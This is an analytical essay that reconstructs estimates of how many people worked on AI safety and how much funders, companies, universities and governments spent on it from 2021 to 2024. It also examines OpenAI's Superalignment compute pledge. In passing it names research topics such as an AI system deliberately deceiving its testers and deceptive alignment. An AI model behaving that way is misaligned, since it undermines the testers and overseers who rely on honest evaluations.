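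Hilton's estimate of 400 doesn't confirm McAleese's estimate of 400, because it partly depends on McAleese's count. If McAleese had counted twice as many people in both categories, Hilton's total would have risen by about a quarter, to roughly 530. The AI Watch estimate is a better check because Rice's database existed before McAleese made his list. Even so, both methods largely counted people at the same well-known organizations and relied on someone's judgement about who was doing relevant work.

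Hilton's rules excluded people who were still building their skills, but one of his inputs, McAleese's count, includes people in training programmes and master's students in its "Other" row. Hilton's adapted figure of 267 is so close to McAleese's total that he can't have removed many of them.

Hilton raised his estimate from 300 to 400 within four months. He wrote that the increase reflected what he hoped was a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. His technical figure from AI Watch barely changed, going from 200 (two-thirds of his original 300) to 196 in his new reading of the database. Most of the increase in the total came from adding Leech's estimate, which had a much higher technical figure.

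Hilton spent about two days on the new version and thought more work wouldn't be worthwhile, because the remaining errors were mostly in the data or in judgements about what counts, and either 300 or 400 supported his conclusion that few people were working on the problem. One reader replied that this still didn't tell him how many people there should be, since 80,000 Hours might have wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000.

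Hilton also estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at organizations with enough data in AI Watch and applied it to the other organizations. His interval runs from 2 to 2,357 people, so the figure is close to a guess. Even so, a count of everyone employed in the field could easily be two or three times as large as a count of researchers.

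### Why Leech's estimate is higher

Leech's adapted figure for governance and strategy, 100, lies between the other two. The whole difference between Leech's count and the others is in technical research, where Leech's figure is more than twice McAleese's and almost three times AI Watch's.

Leech added a share of the 84,000 or more academics working on AI to a count of people at organizations. Even a very small share of a group that large is enough to produce the difference. If organizations supplied about 250 of the 580 technical researchers, the other 330 would be only 0.4 per cent of 84,000. Doubling that share to 0.8 per cent would raise the total to about 910. Nobody knows the percentage to within a factor of two, which is why the interval extends to 1,848.

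Hilton chose to leave out indirect work, and counting academics whose research has another aim does not fit well with that choice. He adjusted the academic share to fit his own definitions and added an estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science. His figure should therefore cover only research aimed at existential risk, but taking a share of computer science is a poor way to identify that research.

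In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) estimated in June that only 100 to 200 people did such research full-time. Leech called this "a serious undercount", since his own very incomplete count of people at organizations had reached 300 two years earlier. Leech's count also met objections in the comments on tlevin's post.

tlevin then checked Leech's list against staff pages. Leech had 34 people doing AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the safety research group had 4. He had 40 at MIRI, where the research page listed 9, and 41 at CHAI. Leech explained that he had expected a scholars' programme at the Oxford institute to grow, which it didn't, and that people with connections to MIRI had told him it had many more researchers than its website showed. At CHAI he had counted PhD students. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote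 that the numbers had been far too high in 2020 and still were.

The disagreement was partly about definitions. As another commenter pointed out, Leech's 300 included strategy and policy researchers, who by his estimate made up half the field. That leaves about 150 technical researchers, in the middle of tlevin's range. Leech still thought the field had grown a lot since 2020. He guessed that it had 350 full-time equivalents by mid-2022, or 600 people if the count included everyone working seriously on at least one alignment project. He didn't want readers to treat the 350 as authoritative.

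Hilton says his adaptation separated Leech's organizations into technical and governance groups and changed the academic share. He doesn't mention correcting the staff numbers that tlevin and Shlegeris had disputed. If he kept those numbers, they make the figure of 580 too high, separately from any error in the academic share.

### The lower counts

tlevin's own figure rests on less evidence than McAleese's. He gave it as an order of magnitude and based it on several older numbers, including the familiar ones of fewer than 100 people for 2017, around 50 for 2018 and 430 from the survey of effective altruists. He also used a claim that an introductory course on AI safety had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom weren't doing technical research themselves. An early draft said "under 1,000", but readers told him this was much too high.

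There was good reason not to take people's descriptions of their own expertise at face value. At an effective altruism conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. tlevin looked at the first five in alphabetical order and found four undergraduates and one PhD student. Surveys that ask people what they work on probably have the same problem to a lesser degree.

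McAleese collected two more low figures from 2022. A LessWrong post estimated that there were about 150 full-time technical researchers. In a Twitter thread, Todd estimated 100, based on about 10 groups of about 10 researchers each, and said there had been about 30 in 2017. He later told McAleese that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the past year's growth.

These counts differ from McAleese's mostly over small new groups and people working outside any group. Without "Other", his table has 197 technical researchers, just inside tlevin's range. The count of 21 groups is about twice Todd's, but 16 of them had 10 people or fewer. McAleese looked for such groups and people individually, so his 277 is probably closer to the number of people who saw themselves as working on AI safety in 2022. The lower figures may be closer to the number of established full-time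 researchers, if most of the people in "Other" were students or trainees.

### People doing the same work under another name

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher whose academic group appears in McAleese's table with seven people, objected to counting only people who work "directly" on existential risk. In a reply to Hilton's estimate, he argued that this leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted. He thought it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude when more AI researchers were independently becoming concerned about the risks. He also pointed out that nobody knows which research will reduce the risk most, so the counts rely partly on one community's opinions about what matters.

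Suppose two PhD students both study how to detect when a model is given unfamiliar inputs. One is at CHAI and mentions existential risk in her papers, while the other is in an ordinary computer vision group and mentions medical scans. McAleese and Hilton would probably both count only the first student, though either student's method might later help make advanced AI safe.

Hilton nearly conceded part of this in September 2022, in reply to a commenter on his first estimate who had asked how there could still be only 300 people after a decade of attention from effective altruists. He answered that the problem had once been so neglected that effective altruists started almost every organization founded to work on it, which made AI safety a subset of their movement. By this reasoning, the counts roughly measure how many effective altruists work on AI and are much less informative about how many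 researchers work on the technical problems.

McAleese accepted a similar criticism of his later recount, agreeing that he was counting people at AI safety organizations and using that number as a proxy for the size of the field. His count would leave out someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add another category for such people.

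Publications give only a rough idea of how many people the counts leave out. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which surveys the literature under a broad definition, reports about 30,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, an average of 5,000 a year. McAleese cites a study that looked only at Alignment Forum posts and alignment preprints and found just over 400 new ones in 2022.

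Much of that gap comes from subjects that most people counting the field exclude, such as gender bias and algorithmic fairness. But ETO also counts work on data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from, and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krueger's objection is strongest for topics like these, because the research can look the same whatever the author is worried about. It also affects estimates of how neglected the field is, since a newcomer to one of these topics may be joining thousands of researchers rather than a few hundred. The objection is weaker for problems that arise only with very capable AI, such as a system deliberately deceiving its testers, because fewer people had any other reason to study them in 2022.

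## The 2023 tally of grants by funder

After estimating headcount, McAleese published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in July 2023. He wrote it mainly to help people find grants, but it includes a chart of yearly funding for AI safety alone. Tyler Maule's series had combined that funding with money for biosecurity and other risks. McAleese revised the post on 2 January 2024 to add the data then available for 2023, and again in January 2025 to add 2024.

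### How McAleese selected the grants

McAleese picked out the AI safety grants from the published grants of four funders (Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the FTX Future Fund) and totaled them by year. As in his headcount, he counted only work aimed at risks from advanced AI, so the tally leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs.

For Open Philanthropy, he seems to have used the funder's own label, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Grants with that label and a 2022 date total $72.3 million, close to his figure of about $73 million for the year. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, used the same label to find 107 grants. Grilo had to take the label from the funder's website because only three of those grants had it in the downloadable file.

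Open Philanthropy's use of the AI label is sometimes odd. In 2022 it filed $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, under effective altruism community growth. Yet a $110,000 grant for independent journalism about AI has the AI label.

To avoid double counting, McAleese left out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF, which came to $3.1 million in 2023. If about a third of the LTFF's money went to other causes, this also excludes roughly $1 million that never reached AI safety. McAleese describes no similar correction for SFF, which has also given to the LTFF. The part of SFF's $2.1 million gift in 2021 that the LTFF spent on AI safety may therefore be counted twice in that year's total.

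The chart mostly leaves out smaller funds, individual donors, academic grants and what companies spend on their own researchers, so McAleese says its totals are probably conservative. One reader asked about Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which both advise donors. McAleese replied that Longview was a smaller funder and that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, while the donations from Founders Pledge didn't look very relevant to AI safety. Leaving out Longview avoids some double counting but also omits any money Longview moved from other donors.

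Small donors would add little to the total. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, donated $22.7 million in 2021. About 10 per cent of such donations go to charities concerned with the long-term future, and McAleese guessed from these figures that about $1 million a year goes to AI safety.

### Totals for 2021 to 2023

The text of McAleese's post gives figures by funder for 2022 and 2023, but not for 2021. The 2021 total comes from a reader who found a mistake in the chart's smoothed trend line and posted the underlying yearly totals of $90.8 million for 2021 and $118.7 million for 2022. The 2021 split in the table is an estimate that takes the SFF and LTFF figures from the review for donors and assigns the rest to Open Philanthropy.

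| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $74m | $73m | $46m |
| SFF | about $14m | $7m | $30m |
| LTFF | about $3m | $5m | $4.3m |
| FTX Future Fund, to 1 August 2022 | none | $32m | none |
| Total | $91m | $117m | $80m |

Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure may be at least $4 million too low. In the first version of the post, McAleese credited SFF with about $30 million since 2019, including $7 million in 2022 and $13 million in the first round of 2023. That leaves about $10 million for 2019 to 2021, which is less than the reviewer counted for 2021 alone.

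Either way, McAleese's 2021 total almost certainly includes the $47 million that Open Philanthropy gave to CSET, a Washington think tank that works mainly on near-term AI issues. Without CSET, the reviewer's estimates for all three funders add up to less than $39 million, and no other category in the first version of the chart could account for the other $52 million. Removing CSET lowers the 2021 total to about $44 million, which makes the increase from 2021 to 2022 about $75 million instead of $28 million.

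In 2023 SFF gave $23 million more than the year before, which offset most of the $27 million drop at Open Philanthropy. The SFF figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a programme started in 2022 that planned to give away $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, in its first round. Without that $5 million, SFF would still have given more than three times as much as in 2022.

The LTFF's figures look steadier than they should because McAleese changed the share he assigned to AI safety. He counted about half of the fund's $10 million for 2022. For 2023 he estimated the share at two-thirds of $6.67 million, which comes to $4.4 million, though he wrote $4.3 million. If he had used the same share in both years, his estimate of the fund's AI safety giving would have fallen by a third, as its total giving did, instead of by 14 per cent.

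His cumulative total for the LTFF is also too low. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's total giving since 2017 at about $20 million. But the fund's grants for 2022 and 2023 come to almost $17 million, and the review for donors found nearly $5 million for 2021. Those three years add up to almost $22 million, before counting any grants from 2017 to 2020. The fund's public list was badly out of date in 2021, and McAleese may have been working from a list that still had gaps. The error hardly affects the total for the field because the sums are small.

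The Open Philanthropy figure for 2023 matters more, and it includes only grants the funder had published by January 2, 2024. The January 2025 revision still gives $46 million in its text. Grants often appear in the database late. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a later tally covering all causes, thought the database might be missing as much as half of 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. That tally came out before the end of 2025, so the gap for 2023 was probably smaller in early January 2024. But if a fifth of the 2023 grant money was missing, the true figure would be about $57 million.

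Open Philanthropy's figures for earlier years seem to have changed little between versions. Its cumulative AI total rose by $29 million, from $307 million in July 2023 to $336 million in January 2024, which implies that the first version already included about $17 million of the $46 million for 2023. The posted spreadsheet total for 2023 was then $30.9 million. Subtracting SFF's $13 million leaves almost $18 million for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, which is consistent with that estimate.

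### How much the yearly totals jump

The older totals vary much more than those in the table: $43 million in 2017, $4 million in 2018, $64 million in 2019 and $20 million in 2020. The average for 2017 to 2019 is $37 million, close to the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019 by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over the same three years.

In all three versions of the post, McAleese gives the average annual increase as about $13 million. This matches the slope of the straight line that best fits the totals for 2014 to 2022. Adding $80 million for 2023 lowers the slope to about $12 million. Neither number is much use for predicting the next year's total, given how far the totals are from the line.

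Grilo had already looked for a trend in Open Philanthropy's AI grants alone. He adjusted them for inflation and fitted a line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year and accounts for 42 per cent of the variation between years. The p-value is 0.114, so if there were no real trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Grilo subtracted the p-value from one and reported about 90 per cent confidence that giving had increased. This is a common misreading of a p-value, although giving very probably did increase. He also extended the line to predict $105 million in 2025, but seven uneven totals are a weak basis for a forecast.

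### Grant sizes and who gets them

McAleese's median and average grant sizes are for AI safety grants over each funder's whole history. He gives no average for the LTFF.

| Funder | Median, July 2023 | Median, January 2024 | Average, July 2023 | Average, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | $257,000 | $1.7m | $1.67m |
| SFF | $216,000 | $100,000 | $390,000 | $274,000 |
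| LTFF | $23,000 | $25,000 | not given | not given |

SFF's median grant fell by more than half in six months, probably because McAleese changed what he counted. Dividing the fund's total by its average grant gives about 77 grants in the first version ($30 million) and 193 in the second ($53 million). SFF is unlikely to have made 116 AI safety grants in half a year if it made only 77 in the previous four and a half years. The second version includes Lightspeed Grants and may include older, smaller SFF grants that McAleese had missed.

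The gap between the average and the median gives a rough idea of how much of the money the largest grants take. After Thomas Kwa, who had also caught the double counting in McAleese's headcount, questioned the statistics in Grilo's post, Grilo tested the sizes of Open Philanthropy's grants. They clearly didn't follow a bell curve, but they were consistent with a lognormal distribution. In a lognormal distribution the average and the median are related by

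average ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For Open Philanthropy the ratio is 6.5, so σ is about 1.93. The largest tenth of its grants should then account for about 74 per cent of the money. For SFF the ratio is 2.7 and the same calculation gives about 55 per cent, though nobody seems to have tested whether its grants follow the same distribution.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants come close to the prediction. The largest five of its 47 grants under the AI label, just over a tenth, account for 67 per cent of the money. The biggest entry, $14.5 million, covers a group of alignment projects working with deep learning, so there were more recipients than entries.

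Most of Open Philanthropy's money goes to organizations with staff. In 2023 it gave $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and $2.6 million to EleutherAI for interpretability research. SFF gives smaller sums to similar organizations, such as $882,000 to Apollo Research and $341,000 to AI Impacts. An LTFF grant of $25,000 can pay for a few months of research or training for one person, but not for a team.

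The LTFF may therefore reach more people than its share of the money suggests. Open Philanthropy's $46 million would fund about 28 grants at its average grant size. The LTFF's $4.3 million would fund 86 if its average grant is twice its median. Independent researchers and heads of research groups could have faced very different funding conditions in 2023, even if the field's total had not changed.

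### One grant to Epoch AI

One of Open Philanthropy's larger AI grants of 2023 was $6,922,565 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning. Open Philanthropy describes the grant as general support for research that helps forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, dates it to April 2023.

This grant is 15 per cent of Open Philanthropy's total for the year and more than the LTFF gave to AI safety in total. If Open Philanthropy had made it four months earlier, its total would have been about $80 million in 2022 and $39 million in 2023. The drop between the two years would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37 per cent, even though recipients would have received the same amount of money.

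Dates can differ by that much even when everyone agrees that a grant took place. Epoch AI lists its next general support grant, $4,132,488, under April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a page from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the same amount as a two-year grant awarded in February 2025. A tally would therefore put the money in 2024 or 2025 depending on whether it used recipients' lists or the foundation's.

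The gap between the two dates also affects how long the 2023 grant seems to have lasted. If Epoch spent the grant evenly until its next general support arrived, it spent about $5.2 million in 2023 by its own dates, or about $2.8 million by Good Ventures' dates. Both figures are well below the $6.9 million in a tally of awards.

### The $189 million table

One commenter on McAleese's post found it valuable but confusingly laid out, so they combined its figures with those from a few other sources in a single table. The table estimates how much each funding source would give in 2024, for a total of $189 million. The commenter first gave the total as $169 million, then corrected it after another reader caught the addition error.

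The total is more than twice the $80 million that McAleese's three active funders gave in 2023, partly because it covers more sources. McAleese's own figures add up to about $145 million if they include everything he assigns an amount to, such as safety teams at companies, university research and two new $10 million industry funds. The commenter also included the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which McAleese leaves out of his summary of other sources.

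The FLI row adds $30 million. The commenter valued the cryptocurrency gift at $600 million, guessed that FLI could get $300 million for it, and spread that over ten years. Another reader of McAleese's post reckoned that funding for the field would rise by half if FLI spent 10 per cent a year of a gift of more than $500 million.

In reply to the table, one reader rightly doubted that FLI would spend anything like $30 million in 2024. Replacing that guess with FLI's actual expenses of $17.4 million lowers the table's total to about $176 million. Another reader suggested that FLI could distribute around $20 million through SFF's grant rounds, to which it had contributed before. If it did, a table with separate rows for FLI and SFF could count that money twice.

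The figure in the Taskforce row depends on how many years the government's announced £100 million would cover, which the commenter noted was unclear. At the exchange rate McAleese uses for other British funding, £100 million is about $127 million. Spread over five years, it would add about $25 million a year, but spent in one year it would exceed the combined 2023 grants of Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF.

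Open Philanthropy's row is a projection from past grants, and using 2022 instead of 2023 as the base year raises it by $27 million. One reader wanted to add the $10 million in research grants that OpenAI had announced in December 2023. The table is a reasonable list of possible funding sources, but $189 million is too speculative to use as a measure of the field's funding in either year.

### The objection to the definition

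McAleese opens *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* by describing AI safety as a field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI and ensuring that it benefits humanity. A commenter called this a bad definition. He argued that AI safety is one branch of research and development, plus supporting activities such as training, outreach and grantmaking. He would use "AI risk mitigation" for the whole range of work that reduces the risk, which also includes policy work, activism, information security and start-ups that try to make AI less harmful.

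He is right that the opening sentence is too broad, since it would include research on biased hiring software. But McAleese defines the tally itself more narrowly, to cover only risks from advanced AI. The objection matters more for work that fits this definition but isn't technical research.

Judging by the recipients and titles, about $27 million of the $72 million Open Philanthropy granted in 2022 went to policy, forecasting and journalism. Nearly half of that was a single $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and their effects. The commenter would also put Ought outside AI safety, and it received $5 million of the FTX Future Fund's $32 million. Without the $27 million and Ought's $5 million, the 2022 total for the four funders falls from $117 million to about $85 million.

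The same rule would exclude the $47 million for CSET in 2021 and the $6.9 million for Epoch in 2023. McAleese had listed both organizations as non-technical in his headcount. His funding chart is therefore best read as covering both technical and non-technical work, and dividing its totals by the number of technical researchers will overestimate the funding per researcher.

Other readers questioned the boundary for different reasons. One pointed out that research on unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes could also affect existential risk, for example by helping to prevent social instability or great-power conflict. He wondered what share of AI ethics work this applied to and thought it would be much harder to measure. McAleese replied that he expected near-term problems to be less neglected because they are more visible. That is a reason for a donor to prefer other work,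 but it doesn't settle whether to count the research as spending on reducing existential risk.

Another commenter argued that some of the technical research in the tally, including interpretability, might make a catastrophe more likely. He reasoned that more useful AI systems need some steering, so research on steering them can also help companies build them. If he is right, part of the $2.6 million for EleutherAI's interpretability work might have increased the risk. Grant databases record funders' aims, so a tally built from them can't show whether the research reduced the risk.

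## Spending by companies, universities and governments

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates company and university spending, which its chart of grants leaves out, at about $32 million a year for four companies and about $1 million for universities. It also lists several public and industry programmes that began in 2023. Adding all of this to the $80 million that the three active funders it covers gave in 2023 could raise the total by about 40 per cent or more than triple it, depending mostly on whether announcements count as spending.

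### The company model

McAleese wanted to know what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were non-profits like MIRI or Redwood Research. He multiplied the number of people on each team by their median salary and doubled the result:

yearly cost = team size × median gross salary × 2

The doubling covers everything an employer pays for besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits typically add about 30 per cent, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. McAleese compared total expenses with wages in the tax returns of two non-profits. The ratio was 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood, and he settled on 2 as a rule of thumb.

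| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5m |
| All four | | | | $32m ($19–54m) |

For OpenAI, doubling the salary gives $580,000, which McAleese rounded up to $600,000. At $600,000 each, 5 to 20 people cost $3 million to $12 million. His range extends to $20 million, probably because he also gave the salaries a range. He built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws random values from the ranges a user enters. Using the midpoint of each team's range gives 60 people and $30.5 million, close to his total of $32 million.

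The low ends of the four rows add up to $12 million and the high ends to $73 million. McAleese's range of $19–54 million is narrower because, unlike in his 2022 headcount, he didn't simply add up the ends.

The Anthropic row doesn't follow his rule, since twice $360,000 is $720,000. Using that figure adds $3 million for a team of 25. The choice of multiplier makes a bigger difference. The four companies would spend about $26 million a year with MIRI's ratio and about $53 million with Redwood's. A multiplier of 2 is probably too low, because the company teams run experiments on language models, as Redwood does, while MIRI has done mostly theoretical work. Even the average of the two ratios, 2.45, would give $39 million.

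McAleese's model also estimates what the teams would cost as non-profits but uses company salaries, which is odd. At the $300,000 per company researcher in Seb Farquhar's 2017 tally, 60 people would cost $18 million. In McAleese's model, a pay rise at Anthropic increases the company's contribution to AI safety even if its researchers do the same work. That is reasonable in an estimate of company spending, but it makes the $32 million a poor measure of how much research the companies do.

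### Team sizes

The team sizes in the cost model don't match McAleese's headcount for 2022. The headcount gave DeepMind and OpenAI 20 technical people each, while in the model 20 is the maximum for each company and the midpoint is 12.5. Anthropic had 15 people in the headcount but has a midpoint of 25 in the model. Using the headcount for these three companies and the model's midpoint of 10 for Conjecture gives $8 million for DeepMind, $12 million for OpenAI, $9 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, which again totals $32 million. The match is a coincidence, but it means that the choice between the two sets of figures hardly affects the total.

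Counting policy staff would raise the estimate of company spending. The headcount includes 10 non-technical people at each of DeepMind and OpenAI, who would add $10 million at McAleese's cost per person. His grant totals include policy and strategy work, so a company figure that leaves it out isn't quite comparable.

A later report suggests that OpenAI's team was larger than the model allows. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) put the team at about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. At $600,000 each, 25 people cost $15 million a year, twice the model's midpoint for OpenAI. Kahn also counted at least six safety researchers from other teams who had left in the preceding months, so the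 25 were not the company's whole safety staff.

When OpenAI disbanded the team, it reassigned the remaining members within the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research teams. An estimate that counted only named safety teams would show a loss of 25 people and $15 million a year, even if most of those people continued similar research.

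It is also hard to tell who at a company works on safety. McAleese lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, among OpenAI's contributions to the field. Companies also use the method to make chatbots more useful to customers. McAleese counted 1,268 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn. Classifying 100 more of them as safety staff because they worked on such methods would raise the estimate by $60 million.

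McAleese updated his grant figures in January 2025 but kept his estimate of $32 million for company spending. The estimate is therefore a single yearly rate and can't show whether company spending grew between 2022 and 2024. Adding it to the $80 million in 2023 grants gives a total of $112 million, or $99 million to $134 million using the low and high ends of his range.

### Computing power and OpenAI's pledge

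The largest omission is probably computing power, or compute, which McAleese cites as a reason to think his estimate is conservative. He allows $600,000 for each person at OpenAI, of which about $377,000 goes to salary, taxes and benefits. The remaining $223,000 has to cover compute, office space, travel and everything else, so a team of 25 would have at most $5.6 million a year for compute.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, pledged 20 per cent of the compute the company had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling superhuman AI. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, it wouldn't grow as OpenAI bought more chips.

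OpenAI's wording did not specify when the team would get the compute. The company wrote that it was dedicating the 20 per cent "over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to read this. The source said it could mean 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first with most of it in the last year. The table shows how much these readings differ, assuming for illustration that 100 per cent would have cost $1 billion a year.

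| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent each year | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| 5 per cent each year | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| 1 per cent at first, the rest at the end | $10m | $10m | $10m | $170m |

On the first two readings, the pledge would have been worth more each year than McAleese's estimate for all four companies. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in 2023 and 2024 and still have been on schedule when it disbanded the team ten months after making the pledge.

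About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 per cent. It got far less through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

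The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But Leike had already written publicly, after resigning, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Some of the sources also spoke despite fearing they could lose their jobs or vested equity. (Equity is another cost that a model based on gross salaries may omit.) The account is credible enough that no tally should count the pledge as money spent.

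OpenAI can be defended on the wording of its pledge. It promised the compute to the alignment problem, called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. Compute that those teams used on alignment could count towards the 20 per cent, and Kahn's sources described only what one team received. Without a definition of alignment work or a record of how much compute it used, an outsider can't check the pledge on this reading either.

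The Superalignment team did get some compute, since it published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The $32 million is probably too low for this reason, but the pledge can't be used to estimate by how much, and Kahn gives no figure for the compute the team used.

### Universities

McAleese's estimates for universities run from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower figure includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the upper one adds work by other academics that might help with AI safety. His best guess is about $1 million, which he calls conservative.

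He tried to count only research that effective altruist funders had not paid for, such as an AI safety PhD funded by a government scholarship. He was fairly sure that most of the academic groups he knew of, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, got their money from funders like Open Philanthropy, so their grants were already in his chart. He also left out the costs of teaching and university buildings, although some grants in his chart pay for training and office space.

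The US National Science Foundation spends about $98 million a year on graduate fellowships for about 2,000 students, or $49,000 each. At that rate, $220,000 would pay for four or five students, $1 million for about 20 and $64 million for about 1,300. Twenty publicly funded students worldwide seems low, even on a strict definition. A few million dollars a year seems more plausible, though it would add little to an $80 million total.

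Public spending on AI is so large that a small share of it can exceed McAleese's estimate. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, NSF funded over $800 million of AI-related activities in the 2023 fiscal year. If 1 per cent of that was relevant to catastrophic risk, NSF alone contributed $8 million. McAleese describes a British grant of £117 million, announced in 2022, for 10 to 15 centres that train PhD students in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one of its priority areas. If one centre in twelve worked on the kind of safety he means and spent its share over four years, that would be about $3 million a year, three times his figure for all universities.

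The rival argument extends the reasoning behind Gavin Leech's count of academics to funding. McAleese cites one such estimate, which found that academia, even after a steep discount, contributes about as much as effective altruism. Applying this estimate to 2023 would add $80 million and double the total, which is more than McAleese's own upper figure.

The comparison is uneven because it discounts academic work but counts grants in full. If universities spend $400 million on related research, and each dollar does a fifth as much good as a dollar aimed directly at the problem, academia would contribute the equivalent of $80 million. McAleese's chart doesn't discount anything, apparently not even the $47 million for CSET's mostly near-term work. The rival argument may be right about how much useful work universities do, but its discounted estimate shouldn't go in the same column as undiscounted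 grants.

### Public and industry programmes announced in 2023

In 2023 two governments and several companies announced programmes worth about $167 million in total, roughly twice what McAleese's three funders gave that year. Very little of that money can have reached researchers before 2024.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | First awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20m over two years | by 1 November 2023 |
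| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | £100m (about $127m) | own staff, from mid-2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | over $10m | April 2024 |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10m | probably 2024 |

NSF planned to award $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and McAleese adds $10 million to his academic figure for 2023, bringing it to $11 million. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Benton Institute's *NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November, so the recipients had at most a few months to spend anything that year. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) allowed projects to last up to three or four years, depending on their size. Spread evenly over that time, the first round comes to about $3 million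 a year.

Open Philanthropy, which is already in the chart, provided $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Adding NSF's awards to Open Philanthropy's therefore counts that $5 million twice. If it was split equally between the two rounds, $7.5 million of McAleese's $10 million for 2023 is not already counted under Open Philanthropy.

Much of the research also falls outside the usual definition of AI safety. McAleese expected the programme to cover adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, interpretability and perhaps deceptive alignment, where a system only appears to share its developers' aims. NSF invited work on reverse-engineering models and on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, but ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Many of the first 11 projects concern robots, vehicles or power grids,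 including one that planned to stress-test the software of self-driving cars.

Judging by NSF's summaries, only the projects at Harvard and at UCLA with the University of Illinois are mainly about generative AI. If all 11 grants were the same size, those two together received about $2 million. A University of Wisconsin–Madison project on detecting unfamiliar data is harder to classify. It is the kind of work David Krueger had in mind when he objected to counting researchers by their motives.

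The British taskforce has by far the largest effect on any total. Counting all of its £100 million in 2023 would raise that year's total from $80 million to about $207 million. The change from 2022 would then be a rise of over three-quarters instead of a fall of nearly a third. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, Britain was investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation.

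Spending appears to have started slowly, judging by staff numbers. The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, reported that the responsible government department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had over 30 technical researchers. Even at the $400,000 per person that McAleese assumes for DeepMind, a team of 30 would cost $12 million a year, and the team was much smaller for most of 2023. Unless the taskforce spent heavily on compute and outside contracts, it used only a small part of the £100 million that year.

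The AI Safety Fund took even longer to pay out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it on 25 October 2023. According to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the administrators expected to call for proposals within a few months. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* timeline dates the first grants, for ways of testing advanced models, to April 2024. The forum did not announce a second group of 11 recipients, which received more than $5 million, until December 2025.

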